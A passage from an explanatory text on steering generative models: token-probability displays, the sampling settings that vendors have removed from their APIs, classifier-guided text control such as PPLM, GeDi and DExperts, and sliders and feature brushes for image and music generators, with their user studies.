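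Still, there is a reason to show people such numbers. According to the survey *Machine Generated Text* (2022), untrained readers identified GPT-3 text no better than chance, and one study found that automatic detectors did best on the text that fooled people.

An AI code-completion tool could use the display to highlight the tokens it was least likely to generate, so that the programmer checks those first. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos (2023) tested this with 30 programmers under three conditions: no highlights, highlights on the least likely tokens, and highlights on the tokens that a separate model predicted a programmer would edit. Highlighting the predicted edits led to faster work and more targeted changes, but highlighting the least likely tokens was no better than no highlighting.

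That result makes sense, because a low probability often means that several options are equally good. A variable could be called "total", "sum" or "result", and whichever the model picks will look uncertain. A common bug can have a high probability because many people have written it. Participants also preferred highlights that were granular and informative but not overwhelming, which is a reason not to colour every token on a scale.

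Branching views use the same probabilities to offer choices. The interface lists the likeliest candidates at a point in the draft, the user clicks "squirrel" instead of "cat", and the model continues from there. Users only have to recognise a good word instead of recalling it. But a tree with five branches at each of ten tokens has almost ten million paths, and most of the early branches are words like "The" and "In", which don't show where the text will go. It probably works better to branch at a few chosen points and show a full sentence or paragraph for each option. The probability beside a branch describes only its next token, so a dull opening may lead to the best paragraph.

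### Why 87 percent likely is not 87 percent true

The probability shown next to a word is how likely the model is to write that token at that point, though readers may mistake it for the model's confidence in the statement. In the worked example, "cat" has a probability of 0.644 at temperature 1 and 0.865 at temperature 0.5, even though the facts about the dog are the same. Neither number is the probability that the dog chased a cat, and a display has to choose which one to show.

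A token's probability can be higher or lower than the probability that the statement is true. After "The capital of Australia is", the model may divide its probability among "Canberra", "the", "located" and "a", all of which can begin a true sentence, so "Canberra" may get a low probability even though it is correct. After "The capital of Australia is Syd", the token "ney" gets a probability close to 1, because hardly anything else completes the word. An interface that highlights low-probability tokens would therefore leave "ney" unmarked, even though the sentence is false. Multiplying the probabilities along the sentence doesn't solve the problem. Twenty tokens at 0.8 each give a product of about 1 percent, and a true sentence can easily score that low because there are so many other ways to say the same thing.

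To turn these numbers into a confidence score, a developer would have to collect many statements, check which are true, and find out how often statements with a given score are true. Without that work, an accurate label would be something like "unusual word here".

### Which models still accept these settings

By the second half of 2026 many of these controls had disappeared from the strongest commercial models. The guides that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write for developers moving to their newer models give this picture:

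| Models | Temperature and top-p | Log probabilities | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported | Not supported | Not mentioned |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning effort "none" | Only with reasoning effort "none" | Not mentioned |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later, Claude Sonnet 5 | Error unless left at the default | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
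| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored, with an error planned for future models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Providers return token probabilities as logarithms, called log probabilities. Reasoning effort sets how much working the model does before it answers. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probability requests unless the effort is "none", a setting that Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack. It is less clear whether GPT-6 models accept logit bias. Unofficial notes by a developer who writes as mixaill76 list it, along with the repetition penalties, among the settings that cause errors on OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2. Anyone who needs logit bias on a GPT-6 model should therefore try a request before designing around it.

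Anthropic recommends prompting as the replacement and notes that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models. Before removing the options, it had restricted them with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, which accepted temperature or top-p but no longer both in one request. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, custom frequency and presence penalties now cause an error.

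Only Google gives a technical reason; OpenAI and Anthropic give no reason in their guides. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, which covers slightly earlier models, explains that Gemini 3's reasoning is optimised for a temperature of 1.0, and that lower values may cause looping or worse performance on complex mathematics and reasoning. This is plausible, since the sampling rule normally applies to the model's reasoning as well as its answer, and a loop in the reasoning can spoil everything after it. In *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user complained that long chats need a lower temperature and top-p. This is an anecdote, but it is also the sort of preference a slider is meant to serve.

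A removed setting does not always produce an error message. Google ignores the values for now, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behavior for Claude Sonnet 5 requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. An application could keep showing a temperature slider that does nothing, and users might think it works because replies vary anyway. Developers can check by sending the same prompt twenty times at each end of the slider and comparing how much the replies vary.

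To continue from a word the user has picked, a branching view also has to send the model a half-written reply. For the models in the table, Anthropic and Google now reject requests that end with one. A developer can instead paste the draft into the prompt and ask the model to carry on, but the model may then rephrase what the user chose.

Developers can still constrain a model's output. OpenAI supports this across GPT-6 under the name Structured Outputs, and Anthropic suggests it as a substitute for half-written replies. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* recommends making output more predictable with JSON schemas, which specify the fields an answer must contain, or with the thinking level, Google's name for reasoning effort.

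The other controls remain available on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. EmpirioLabs' *Gemma 4 26B-A4B API*, a reseller's page for one of Google's open models, lists a temperature from 0 to 2 and an adjustable top-p. Developers who run these models on their own machines have access to the logits, so they can apply any rule in this section and display any probability.

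## Steering text with control codes and classifiers

In 2019, language models mostly continued whatever text they received. A model given "Write a cheerful paragraph about potatoes" would probably not have produced one, and might have added another writing exercise instead. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers developed several ways to set a text's topic or tone without asking for it in words. Their models are tiny by current standards, but some of the arithmetic is still used.

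### One unit that tracked sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict text one byte, or roughly one character, at a time. They then built a classifier on the network's 4,096 units to separate positive from negative reviews, and found that it relied almost entirely on one unit. A threshold on that unit's value classified film reviews with 92.3 percent accuracy, compared with 92.9 percent using all 4,096 units. The network was not trained to detect opinions, but it may have learned to track them because whether a reviewer likes a product affects which words come next.

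The researchers clamped the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated text. At +1, it produced "Best hammock ever!" At −1, it produced a complaint that ended "A waste of time and money." The control was imperfect, since one of the negative samples began "Great little item." The researchers printed samples but did not ask people to rate them. It is also unusual for one neuron to track a concept this clearly, and this network was trained only on reviews, so the result is weak evidence that a general model has a single neuron for warmth.

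### Sliders for a poem

Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Hafez*, gave the controls to the public. A user of their poetry generator types a topic, and the program picks rhyme words and rules out any line that breaks the metre. A neural network then chooses among the words that remain. The program scores each candidate word by adding a style term to the network's own log probability:

score = log p(word) + w₁·f₁(word) + w₂·f₂(word) + …

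Each f measures one quality of the word, such as whether it starts with the same consonant as the word before, how long it is, or how positive it is according to a published list. Each w is the position of a slider. Each slider applies the logit bias of the previous section to a whole list of words, under a name that a user can understand. In one example, after the user raised sentiment and alliteration, "A lonely part of you and me tonight" became "A lovely dream of you and me tonight".

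In the evaluation, paid online participants rated a default poem, then made and rated at least five adjusted versions. In 71 percent of the 62 completed tasks, at least one adjusted poem got more stars than the default, and the default ranked best in only 10 percent. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the default would have ranked best only about one time in six if the ratings had been random. A separate group of 18 people agreed with the original ranking in 72 percent of cases, so the chosen poems probably were better. But the study had no group that changed the settings at random, so the gain may have come from seeing more poems rather than from the controls.

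According to USC Viterbi's *A Rose is a Rose is an Algorithm*, Hafez produced more than 10,000 poems in its first nine months.

### Codes learned in training

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) built the control into the model itself. They put a code at the start of every training sequence to name its source, such as Wikipedia, Books, Horror or Reviews, and their 1.63-billion-parameter model learned to predict text given the code. For the prompt "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a scream and a spider when given the Horror code, and "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well" when given the Reviews code. Some training documents began with their web address, so a user could also invent an address containing a date and a subject and get a matching article.

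The developers had to choose the codes before training, and training took about two weeks on 256 processor cores. A code also gives the text the other features typical of its source. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, tested this by having CTRL continue the openings of book chapters under a code for five-star or one-star reviews. Raters scored the results 2.86 and 2.90 out of 5 for positivity, so the codes had no useful effect on tone. The raters also thought about 30 percent of the passages resembled Amazon reviews.

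### The rule behind the classifier methods

The alternative was to leave the large model alone and combine it with a small classifier. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for doing this. For any text written so far,

p(token given attribute) = p(token) × p(attribute given token) ÷ p(attribute)

The last term is the same for every candidate token, so it only rescales the results:

p(token given attribute) ∝ p(token) × p(attribute given token)

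The language model supplies the first factor, and the classifier supplies the second, the probability that the text will have the attribute if this token comes next. Suppose the text so far is "The meeting was", the attribute is formality, and there are three candidate next tokens with invented probabilities.

| Candidate | p(token) | p(formal given token) | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
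| fun | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.172 |
| productive | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.621 |
| long | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.207 |

The products add up to 0.29, and dividing each by 0.29 gives the last column. "Productive" overtakes "fun", which temperature and top-p cannot cause. Raising the classifier's factor to a power adds a strength control. With a power of 2, "productive" gets 0.824, and with a power of 0 the classifier has no effect. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the rule amounts to a logit bias that the program recalculates for every candidate at every step.

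### Following the classifier's gradient

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, applied the rule indirectly, by changing activations. Their method, PPLM, measures an attribute with either a list of topic words or a one-layer classifier. At each step, the program runs the language model, computes how likely the attribute is, and calculates the gradient, which shows how small changes to the stored activations for earlier tokens would raise that likelihood. It shifts the activations in that direction, repeats this 3 to 10 times, and computes new logits from the result. A second term keeps the output close to what the unmodified model would write, because the process would otherwise soon produce nonsense that the classifier scores highly.

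Dathathri and colleagues described the strengths as "control knobs", and a strength of zero restores the original model. Later activation steering is usually much faster because it adds one fixed direction, such as a contrast vector computed from two sets of examples, instead of working out a new change for every token as PPLM does. In tests by Krause and colleagues, a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters took 0.06 seconds per token by itself and 3.1 seconds with PPLM. At those rates, a 250-token reply takes 15 seconds without PPLM and about 13 minutes with it.

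### Reweighting the next token

Three faster methods changed only the probabilities of the next token, not the activations. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) used the rule above unchanged. Its classifier was trained on unfinished passages, each labelled by whether the complete passage had the attribute, so that it could predict whether the finished text would have it. When asked for text about space, the model wrote of "a mysterious ship". "Ship" was not on the list of space words, but it led naturally to "Earth", which was. Checking every token in the vocabulary would be slow, so FUDGE considers only the 200 most likely tokens at each step.

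Krause and colleagues introduced GeDi, which avoids the slow check by using a small language model as the classifier. They trained this model with two codes, one for the desired attribute and one for its opposite. A language model scores its whole vocabulary in one pass, so two passes give each token's probability under both codes, and Bayes' theorem converts these into the probability of the attribute. Comparing the two codes also largely removes the problem that CTRL had with book chapters. For example, a guide model trained on film reviews might give "cinematic" a probability of 0.02 under both codes, so the result is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02), or 0.5, which favours neither side. If "delightful" gets 0.03 under the positive code and 0.003 under the negative one, the result is 0.91. The real calculation also counts the earlier tokens. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token.

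Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two small models, an expert trained on text with the desired attribute and an anti-expert trained on text with the opposite one. Their formula works directly on logits:

new logits = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits from the large model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α is the strength. Suppose two candidate tokens have logits of (2, 1) from the large model, (3, 1) from the expert and (1, 2) from the anti-expert. With α = 1, the new logits are 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The first token's probability rises from 0.731 to 0.982.

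DExperts has nearly the same effect as the Bayes rule. After softmax, adding the difference between the expert and anti-expert logits, scaled by α, multiplies each token's original probability by (expert probability ÷ anti-expert probability)^α. By Bayes' theorem, that ratio is proportional to the odds that the text has the attribute, given the token. DExperts therefore multiplies by these odds raised to the power α, while FUDGE multiplies by the probability of the attribute.

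An interface could let people define their own attributes this way, because the small models need little data. Liu and colleagues found that training on about 650 toxic comments for three minutes on one graphics processor reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi did.

### What the raters found

Each group ran its own human evaluation with its own prompts and raters, so the numbers below are comparable only within a row. The text quality column is scored out of 5 and gives fluency for PPLM and FUDGE, but resemblance to a book for GeDi.

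| Method and goal | What raters judged | Unsteered | Steered | Text quality, unsteered to steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM, topic | Share on topic | 11% | 47% | 3.60 to 3.39 |
| PPLM, sentiment | Share with the right sentiment | 19% | 40% | 3.54 to 2.79 |
| GeDi, positive tone | Positivity out of 5 | 3.18 | 3.65 | 4.18 to 4.19 |
| GeDi, negative tone | Positivity out of 5 | 3.18 | 1.98 | 4.18 to 4.02 |
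| FUDGE, topic | Share on topic | 16% | 78% | 4.11 to 4.30 |

The PPLM figures are for a single draft. Dathathri and colleagues also tried writing several drafts without steering and letting the classifier pick the best. For sentiment, this gave 41.5 percent, about as good as steering one draft, and with better fluency (3.65). Steering several drafts and picking the best gave 73.7 percent. For topic, picking alone reached only 15.8 percent, because few unsteered drafts were on topic. So if a model sometimes produces what the user wants without steering, designers could try offering several drafts before they build a slider.

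Yang and Klein also tested the simplest kind of control, a fixed bonus for every word on a topic list. Raters judged 49 percent of those texts to be on topic but gave them only 2.50 for fluency, and the model often repeated the listed words. FUDGE, whose bonus depends on the context, scored 75 percent on topic and 4.21 for fluency.

In 960 pairwise comparisons, raters judged DExperts less toxic than each alternative more often than the reverse, but its lead over plain GPT-2 was only 10 percentage points. They rated the two equally fluent. How well DExperts controlled sentiment depended heavily on the prompt. An automatic classifier labeled 94 percent of its continuations positive when the prompt was neutral, but only 36 percent when the prompt led GPT-2 to write negative text every time. Fluency also suffered, with perplexity, a measure of how badly another language model predicts the text,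 rising from 29 to 46.

The steering also had off-target effects. When Dathathri and colleagues steered text beginning "The chicken" towards negative sentiment, PPLM produced a passage about chickenpox. In an early trial of DExperts for rewriting sentences, Liu and colleagues turned "Great food but horrible staff and very very rude workers!" into "A very nice restaurant", which has the right tone but drops the reviewer's complaint.

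### Who held the controls

Of these systems, only Hafez was evaluated by letting users adjust the controls. Dathathri and colleagues wrote that a user could tune the knobs, and Liu and colleagues wrote that a practitioner or user could adjust α, but in their experiments the researchers chose the strengths. Liu and colleagues plotted sentiment against fluency and chose 3.2, beyond which further losses in fluency brought smaller gains in sentiment. Krause and colleagues chose GeDi's settings partly by "eyeballing generation quality", and their raters only read finished text. These evaluations show that a method can give text a named attribute, but not that it helps users produce the text they had in mind.

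### After models learned to follow instructions

Developers later trained language models to follow written requests, which made most of this machinery unnecessary for ordinary uses. An instruction works like a control code, but users can write it in any words and developers don't have to choose a list of codes in advance. Getting a cheerful paragraph, for example, no longer requires a classifier trained on thousands of labelled reviews. The older methods still let users set the strength of the steering as a number, and the steering acts at every token. They can also be useful when a model follows an instruction poorly.

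*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWAI, a method that resembles Hafez more than DExperts. SWAI counts how often each token appears in text with a given quality, such as politeness, and in text without it. A token that is three times as common in polite text gets a raw score of about ln 3, or 1.1. SWAI then reduces the scores of rare tokens because their counts are unreliable. At each step, it adds a fixed bias to the highest-scoring tokens among those to which the model already assigns high probability. It needs no extra model and no training. The scores ignore context, so a word typical of polite text would get the same bias in a sarcastic sentence.

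Two small Llama models generated the text, and GPT-4o judged the results. With the larger one, SWAI produced the requested reading level 85 percent of the time, against 37 percent for prompting. There were three levels, so guessing would score about a third. Both were base models, not trained to follow instructions, so prompting was a weak baseline and the result is little evidence about current chat models. GeDi and DExperts also scored close to chance, possibly because they were a poor fit for the task or were set up incorrectly. On toxicity, SWAI was slightly more accurate than DExperts (78 against 77 percent) but had lower recall (38 against 58 percent), meaning it produced fewer of the intended toxic outputs.

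FUDGE, GeDi, DExperts and SWAI need only next-token probabilities from the model they steer, and in 2021 a company's API could supply enough of them. Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 using only the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens at each step. This reduced the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 tries from 52 to 11 percent. Many such options are no longer available for the strongest commercial models, so a developer who wants this kind of control would probably start with an open-weight model.

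## Moving sliders and editing units in image and music generators

The classifier methods of the previous section had to steer a text one token at a time. Many image generators build the whole picture from one latent code, a short list of numbers, so a single change to the code can alter the entire picture. The best-known early kind is the generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its generator turns a random code into an image and is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The font tool's codes had 40 numbers, while the face generators described here use 512 to produce pictures of about a million pixels.

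Codes that lie close together produce similar faces, and moving in a straight line from one code to another changes the face gradually. A slider therefore needs only a direction, which the program adds to the code, as the font tool did. The hard part is finding a direction that changes one quality a person cares about.

### Finding a direction

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, used labelled examples to find slider directions. They generated 500,000 faces and used a classifier to score each one for age, gender, smile, glasses and head pose. For each attribute they kept the 10,000 codes with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, leaving out ambiguous cases such as middle-aged faces. They then trained a linear classifier on 70 percent of these codes to find a flat boundary between, for example, young and old faces. The slider's direction runs at right angles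 to this boundary. For one GAN, the boundaries sorted more than 95 percent of the held-out codes correctly, and more than 75 percent when the test included the ambiguous faces.

The same method worked for picture quality. Shen and colleagues labelled 4,000 malformed faces by hand, and moving along the resulting direction repaired some of the generator's mistakes.

The method also suggests a limit for the slider. Almost every random code lies within 5 units of any such boundary, so codes much further away almost never occurred in training. Shen and colleagues found that faces moved too far no longer looked like the same person.

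*GANSpace* (2020) finds directions without labels, using principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that varies most, and so on. A person moves along each direction and names it after what changes. This takes little work, but the directions may not match single qualities. In a face model, the second direction turned the head but also altered the person's identity and apparent gender. Applying it only in the generator's first three layers turned the head with fewer other changes.

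*StyleCLIP* (2021) lets users edit images with text by using CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a caption fits an image. In one of its three methods, the user supplies a neutral phrase and a target phrase, such as "a face" and "a face with curly hair", and the program looks for internal settings of the generator that change the picture in the way the wording changed. The user can set how strong the edit is and how strictly the program leaves out settings that match the phrase only loosely. Nobody has to label example images, but the slider's accuracy is limited by how well CLIP matches phrases to pictures.

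### The age slider that adds glasses

When Shen and colleagues edited faces to look older, many of the faces also gained glasses. Researchers call this entanglement, and it is the image version of an off-target effect. Faces from their older GAN had nearly the same correlations between attributes as the training photographs, in which older men wore glasses more often. The generator had learned this correlation, which a user of the slider may not want.

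Suppose codes had two numbers, the age direction were (1, 0) and the glasses direction (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding gives the overlap, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. One step towards old age is therefore also 0.6 of a step towards glasses. Shen and colleagues' repair subtracts the shared part:

repaired direction = age − 0.6 × glasses = (1, 0) − (0.36, 0.48) = (0.64, −0.48)

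The overlap with glasses is now 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0. However, a step of the same length along the repaired direction ages the face only 80 percent as much. To age the face by the same amount, the slider has to move the code further, towards the region where the face no longer looks like the same person.

In the older GAN, making a woman look older tended to turn her into a man, and subtracting the gender direction largely solved the problem. StyleGAN, a later generator, converts the random code into a second code before drawing. In that second space, the directions for different attributes were already almost at right angles, so there was nearly nothing to subtract, yet ageing a face still added glasses. When Shen and colleagues rescored 2,000 edited faces, moving along the age direction in the second space raised the classifier's age score by 0.54 and its glasses score by 0.20. In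 the original space, the glasses score rose by 0.32. A developer has to measure the edited pictures because the angle between two directions does not fully predict what a slider will do.

Subtraction also protects only the attributes someone specifies. When Shen and colleagues made the glasses direction independent of age and gender, the hair in one example blended into the background.

Later work builds the separation into training. *CompSlider* (2025) trains several sliders together and penalizes interference between them. *Measured Sliders* (2026) defines each slider by a property that a program can compute from the finished image, such as brightness or colour temperature, and rewards changing that property while keeping the others constant. This works only for qualities that a formula can capture, which excludes qualities such as wisdom or weariness in a face.

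No technique can determine which parts of an image should stay the same when a user moves a slider. *CausalSliders* argues that an age slider should change wrinkles, because ageing causes them, and should leave the background alone. Glasses are a less clear case, since people often need them as they age. An illustrator ageing a character over forty years may welcome the glasses, but someone retouching a passport-style portrait would not.

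### Switching units on and off

Moving along a latent direction changes the whole picture, so a user who wants to add a tree only on the left needs a control that applies to one place. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) found such controls in the units of a GAN's middle layers. Each of a layer's 512 units outputs a coarse grid of numbers that works like a heat map laid over the picture.

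The researchers first looked for units that match objects. A separate program outlined every tree, door and window in the generated images. To compare a unit with the trees, for example, the researchers enlarged the unit's heat map to the size of the picture, kept the areas above a threshold, and divided the area shared by the unit and the trees by the total area they covered. If the unit covers 300 pixels, the trees cover 400, and they share 200, the score is 200 ÷ 500, or 0.4. One unit in a generator of dining rooms scored 0.34 for tables, whatever their colour, material or angle. Annotators also described the 512 units of a living-room generator, and for 201 of those units at least half the annotators chose the same word.

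A unit that matches trees might not help generate them. To test this, Bau and colleagues forced sets of units to zero and then to a high value, and measured how much more tree appeared in the image at the high value. Because there were too many possible sets to test one by one, they gave each unit an adjustable setting from 0 to 1 and had a program adjust the settings to maximise the difference, with a penalty for using many units.

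Bau and colleagues found that switching off 20 units in an image generator removed most of the people, curtains or windows from pictures of conference rooms. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared, and windows in bedrooms were just as hard to remove. They suspect that the generator learned to always include these objects, since its training pictures contain hardly any conference rooms without chairs. They also spent about ten minutes identifying 20 units that produced artefacts. When they switched these off, raters found the new picture more realistic than the original 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for 20 random units.

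GANPaint is an interactive tool that lets users edit a generator's units with a brush. The user picks an object, such as a tree or a door, and paints over part of a generated scene. The program switches the matching units on or off in that area only, and the remaining layers produce the edited image.

Bau and colleagues switched on the same 20 door units at different points in church scenes. Where there was brick or a window, a door appeared, with a size, angle and style that suited the building. In the sky or on a tree, no door appeared. The later layers had evidently suppressed the signal, though the researchers left open how. This helps someone painting a plausible church, because a rough brushstroke produces a well-fitted door. Someone who wants a door in the sky would find that the brush does nothing, and would not know why. The paper's illustrations outline every spot that will accept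 a door, and a tool could show the same outlines before the user paints.

### Note density, and four-part harmony for beginners

*A Hierarchical Latent Vector Model for Learning Long-Term Structure in Music* (2018) introduced MusicVAE, a network that compresses a short sequence of notes into a latent code and rebuilds the notes from it. To make a control for note density, the researchers ranked sequences by density and subtracted the average code of the bottom quarter from the average code of the top quarter. Adding the resulting attribute vector to a melody's code gives a busier version of the melody. The researchers tested this and other attribute vectors on 256 random codes each. On average, each vector changed its intended attribute and had little effect on the others.

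A slider can have the intended effect on average but control individual results only loosely. *Flat Latent Manifolds for Human-machine Co-creation of Music* (2022) scaled the vectors that sliders control by random amounts and measured how closely the music followed, with 1 as a perfect score. On one dataset, MusicVAE with codes of 512 numbers scored 0.74 for note density and 0.56 for velocity, which is how hard the notes are struck. With codes of 32 numbers, the scores were 0.50 and 0.27. The paper was promoting a rival model, but scores like these would mean that moving a slider halfway often doesn't change the music by half as much.

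*Novice-AI Music Co-Creation via AI-Steering Tools for Deep Generative Models* (Louie, Coenen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such controls help beginners. Its program, Cococo, uses a network trained on Bach chorales to fill in missing notes in four-part harmony. In earlier interviews, beginners had felt overwhelmed when the network wrote all four voices at once, so Cococo lets users choose which voices and bars to fill, compare several versions, and set sliders for happy or sad, conventional or surprising, and similar to or different from an example.

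These sliders multiply the network's probability for each note by a second set of probabilities that favours, say, major chords, rather than moving a latent code. The text methods in the previous section use the same kind of reweighting. The slider for surprise sets the temperature, from 1/8 to 2.

Twenty-one people who had played an instrument but had little or no composing experience took part, and each wrote two pieces to match a picture. They spent 15 minutes with Cococo and 15 with a version without the new tools, in varying order, then rated both out of 7.

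| What participants rated | Without the tools | With the tools |
|---|---|---|
| I could control it | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| I could understand it | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| I could express my creative goals | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| The piece felt like mine | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| I learned about composing | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Effort (no significant difference) | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| The piece felt unique (no significant difference) | 5.0 | 5.1 |

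These gains are large for a small study, but they can't all be credited to the sliders, because the tools came as a bundle and much of what participants praised was working on one voice at a time. Huang, Koops and colleagues (2020), in *AI Song Contest*, likewise found that many of 13 teams of musicians and developers took a modular approach to writing a song with AI.

The rating for understanding is also subjective. Some participants expected the "surprising" slider to give shorter, busier notes, but Louie and colleagues report that it did not do so consistently. The ratings came from the composers, not an audience. *Expressive Communication* (2021) pointed out that nobody had tested whether better steering helps people write music that listeners find more musical or that conveys the intended feeling.

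### Sliders and brushes for diffusion models

Most recent image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a number of steps, usually guided by a prompt. They have no compact code that works as conveniently as a GAN's. *Concept Sliders* (2023) therefore makes its change in the model's weights, by training a small add-on called a low-rank adaptor:

new weights = old weights + strength × learned change

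With *Concept Sliders*, a user can define the concept a slider controls with a short text description or, for qualities that are hard to put into words, a few pairs of images. The method can also copy a control from a unit in StyleGAN. In a user study, sliders for realism and for repairing malformed hands made images look significantly more realistic. According to the paper, users can combine more than 50 sliders without spoiling the image. *A Design Space for Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* (2026) compares 51 systems and shows that they often share one operation, adding a change to either a latent code or the weights.

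The user still has to think of the concept. Adobe Research notes that this takes a deep understanding of what the model can vary, which is also the difficulty with prompts. *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes the sliders automatically. It generates many varied images from one prompt, encodes each with CLIP, and uses principal component analysis to find the main ways in which they differ. It then trains an adaptor for each. This applies GANSpace's idea to the finished images. Setup takes time. In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, a 2026 paper that uses the method, researchers trained 64 candidate sliders for each subject, with 3,000 training steps per slider.

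Adobe Research (2026) has also described SliderEdit, an experimental system that splits a written instruction into its individual edits and gives each one a slider to control its strength. The same adaptor handles every edit, so there is no need to train a new one for each attribute.

Diffusion models also have brush interfaces. *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025) describes Paint With Ember, an application by the interpretability company Goodfire. It uses SDXL-Turbo, which is fast enough to redraw a picture almost immediately. At the layer that determines the composition, the picture is a 16-by-16 grid of patches. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder with 10,240 features on the activations of these patches.

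Hundreds of features may be active in one picture, too many to paint with. A second calculation groups features that occur together into three to eight bundles, and a language model labels each bundle, for example "galloping horse" or "grassy field". Painting sets a bundle's strength in the chosen patches, dragging moves it, and erasing sets it to zero. Users can also change the features inside a bundle, which is how Goodfire made a sailboat look more like a large ship.

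The features adapt to their surroundings much as the doors did. A feature for hands held to the face in distress gave a monkey its own paws instead of human hands, and painting a "fighting" feature between two animals made them face each other and bare their teeth. But a single feature sometimes doesn't capture a concept well. Goodfire got a cat's head from a bundle of features, but an odd creature when it used only the strongest feature in that bundle.

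Prompts can conflict with internal controls. An earlier version allowed any prompt, but when the prompt described a different picture from the painted canvas, the results were hard to predict. After testing with users, Goodfire limited the prompt to describing the style. It gives no figures for that testing, so the decision reflects design experience rather than a measured result.

### How people manage with sliders

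*GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022) is the best study of sliders themselves. It asked 138 people to reproduce a target face with between one and ten sliders, using StyleGAN2, a later version of the face generator. The sliders controlled unnamed directions found with GANSpace's method. Each person tried plain sliders and "filmstrip" sliders, which show five small previews of the results at different positions.

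More sliders made the task harder and led people to make more adjustments. Previews made slider movements more purposeful, and participants liked them, but the researchers found no evidence that previews made participants faster or more accurate. Looking at the previews takes attention, which may have offset the benefit. Some participants still couldn't tell what a slider did. Even ten sliders were difficult to use, although earlier interfaces had offered as many as 80.

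The task was easier than real work in that the researchers had made each target by moving the same sliders, so an exact match was always possible. A person with a particular face in mind may find that no combination of sliders produces it. But the task was also harder because the sliders had no labels, which most products would provide.

Research in 2026 has concentrated on making sliders behave evenly. In *SemanticSlider3D*, Wang, Niinuma and colleagues (2026) report that existing image sliders may change the picture only slightly over several positions and then suddenly jump, and that the useful range differs between objects and attributes. *SliderEdit++* (2026) reports the same jumps between neighbouring positions and adds training terms that smooth them out. *Measured Sliders* found the opposite fault as well, a slider defined by text that hardly changed the picture anywhere along its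 length. When the slider was trained on measurements of the finished image instead, the picture followed the requested direction. A calibration step after training then converts the slider's settings into comparable units of actual change. *UniSlider* (2026) aims for steps that look equal to the eye.

Wang and colleagues extended sliders to three-dimensional objects, such as a steak at different degrees of doneness. Their program makes images of the object from several sides, uses an image editor to push some of them to both extremes, and takes the difference between the extremes as the slider's direction. Five assessors compared it on 50 examples with a method that edits flat images and then rebuilds the object, and all five preferred the new method for its range, consistency, quality and preservation of other features. Six people who tried it for design work said it helped them make decisions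 and showed them what the model could do. This is encouraging, but a trial with six people can't establish that the tool works better than prompting.

### What text lacks

According to Goodfire, images are well suited to testing internal controls because anyone can judge them without special knowledge, pixels, unlike tokens, vary continuously, and a person can inspect the result quickly.

Quick inspection matters most for off-target effects. When an age slider adds glasses to a face, the user sees them at once and pulls the slider back. To notice that a warmth slider has dropped the deadline from a letter, the user has to reread the whole letter and compare it with the last draft. An interface can also show five previews of a face beside a slider, whereas reading five versions of a letter would take several minutes. An interface for text can reduce this work by marking the words that changed,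 as DimSteer does, but somebody still has to judge whether the changes matter.

Image sliders are expected to change the output gradually, which is harder to achieve with text. *SAEdit* points out that words give only coarse control over a smile. A user can ask for "a slight smile" or "a wide grin", but a slider can stop anywhere between them. No sentence is exactly halfway between "I must decline" and "I would love to, but I can't". A small push on a language model's activations may leave every token unchanged. A slightly larger one may change a single early word, and everything after it can then differ.

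Music falls between images and text. Its notes are discrete, like words, and people need time to listen to it. But two bars last only a few seconds, and even a beginner can hear when a change makes them sound sad.

Sliders are less necessary for text than for images and music, because almost anyone who can judge a sentence can also retype it. Few people can redraw a mouth or rewrite a tenor line, so a control that does it for them is useful even if it is somewhat imprecise.

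## Finding a neuron or feature in a browser

GANPaint's users could pick "tree" from a menu because its makers had already matched units to objects. A sparse autoencoder for one layer of a language model can have tens of thousands of features, and nobody has checked most of them by hand. Anyone who wants to steer with a feature has to find it first, usually in a feature browser. This is a website that gives each neuron or feature its own page. Neuronpedia, the main public browser, lets people search 50 million neurons and features.

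### What a feature page shows

| Part of the page | How the software makes it |
|---|---|
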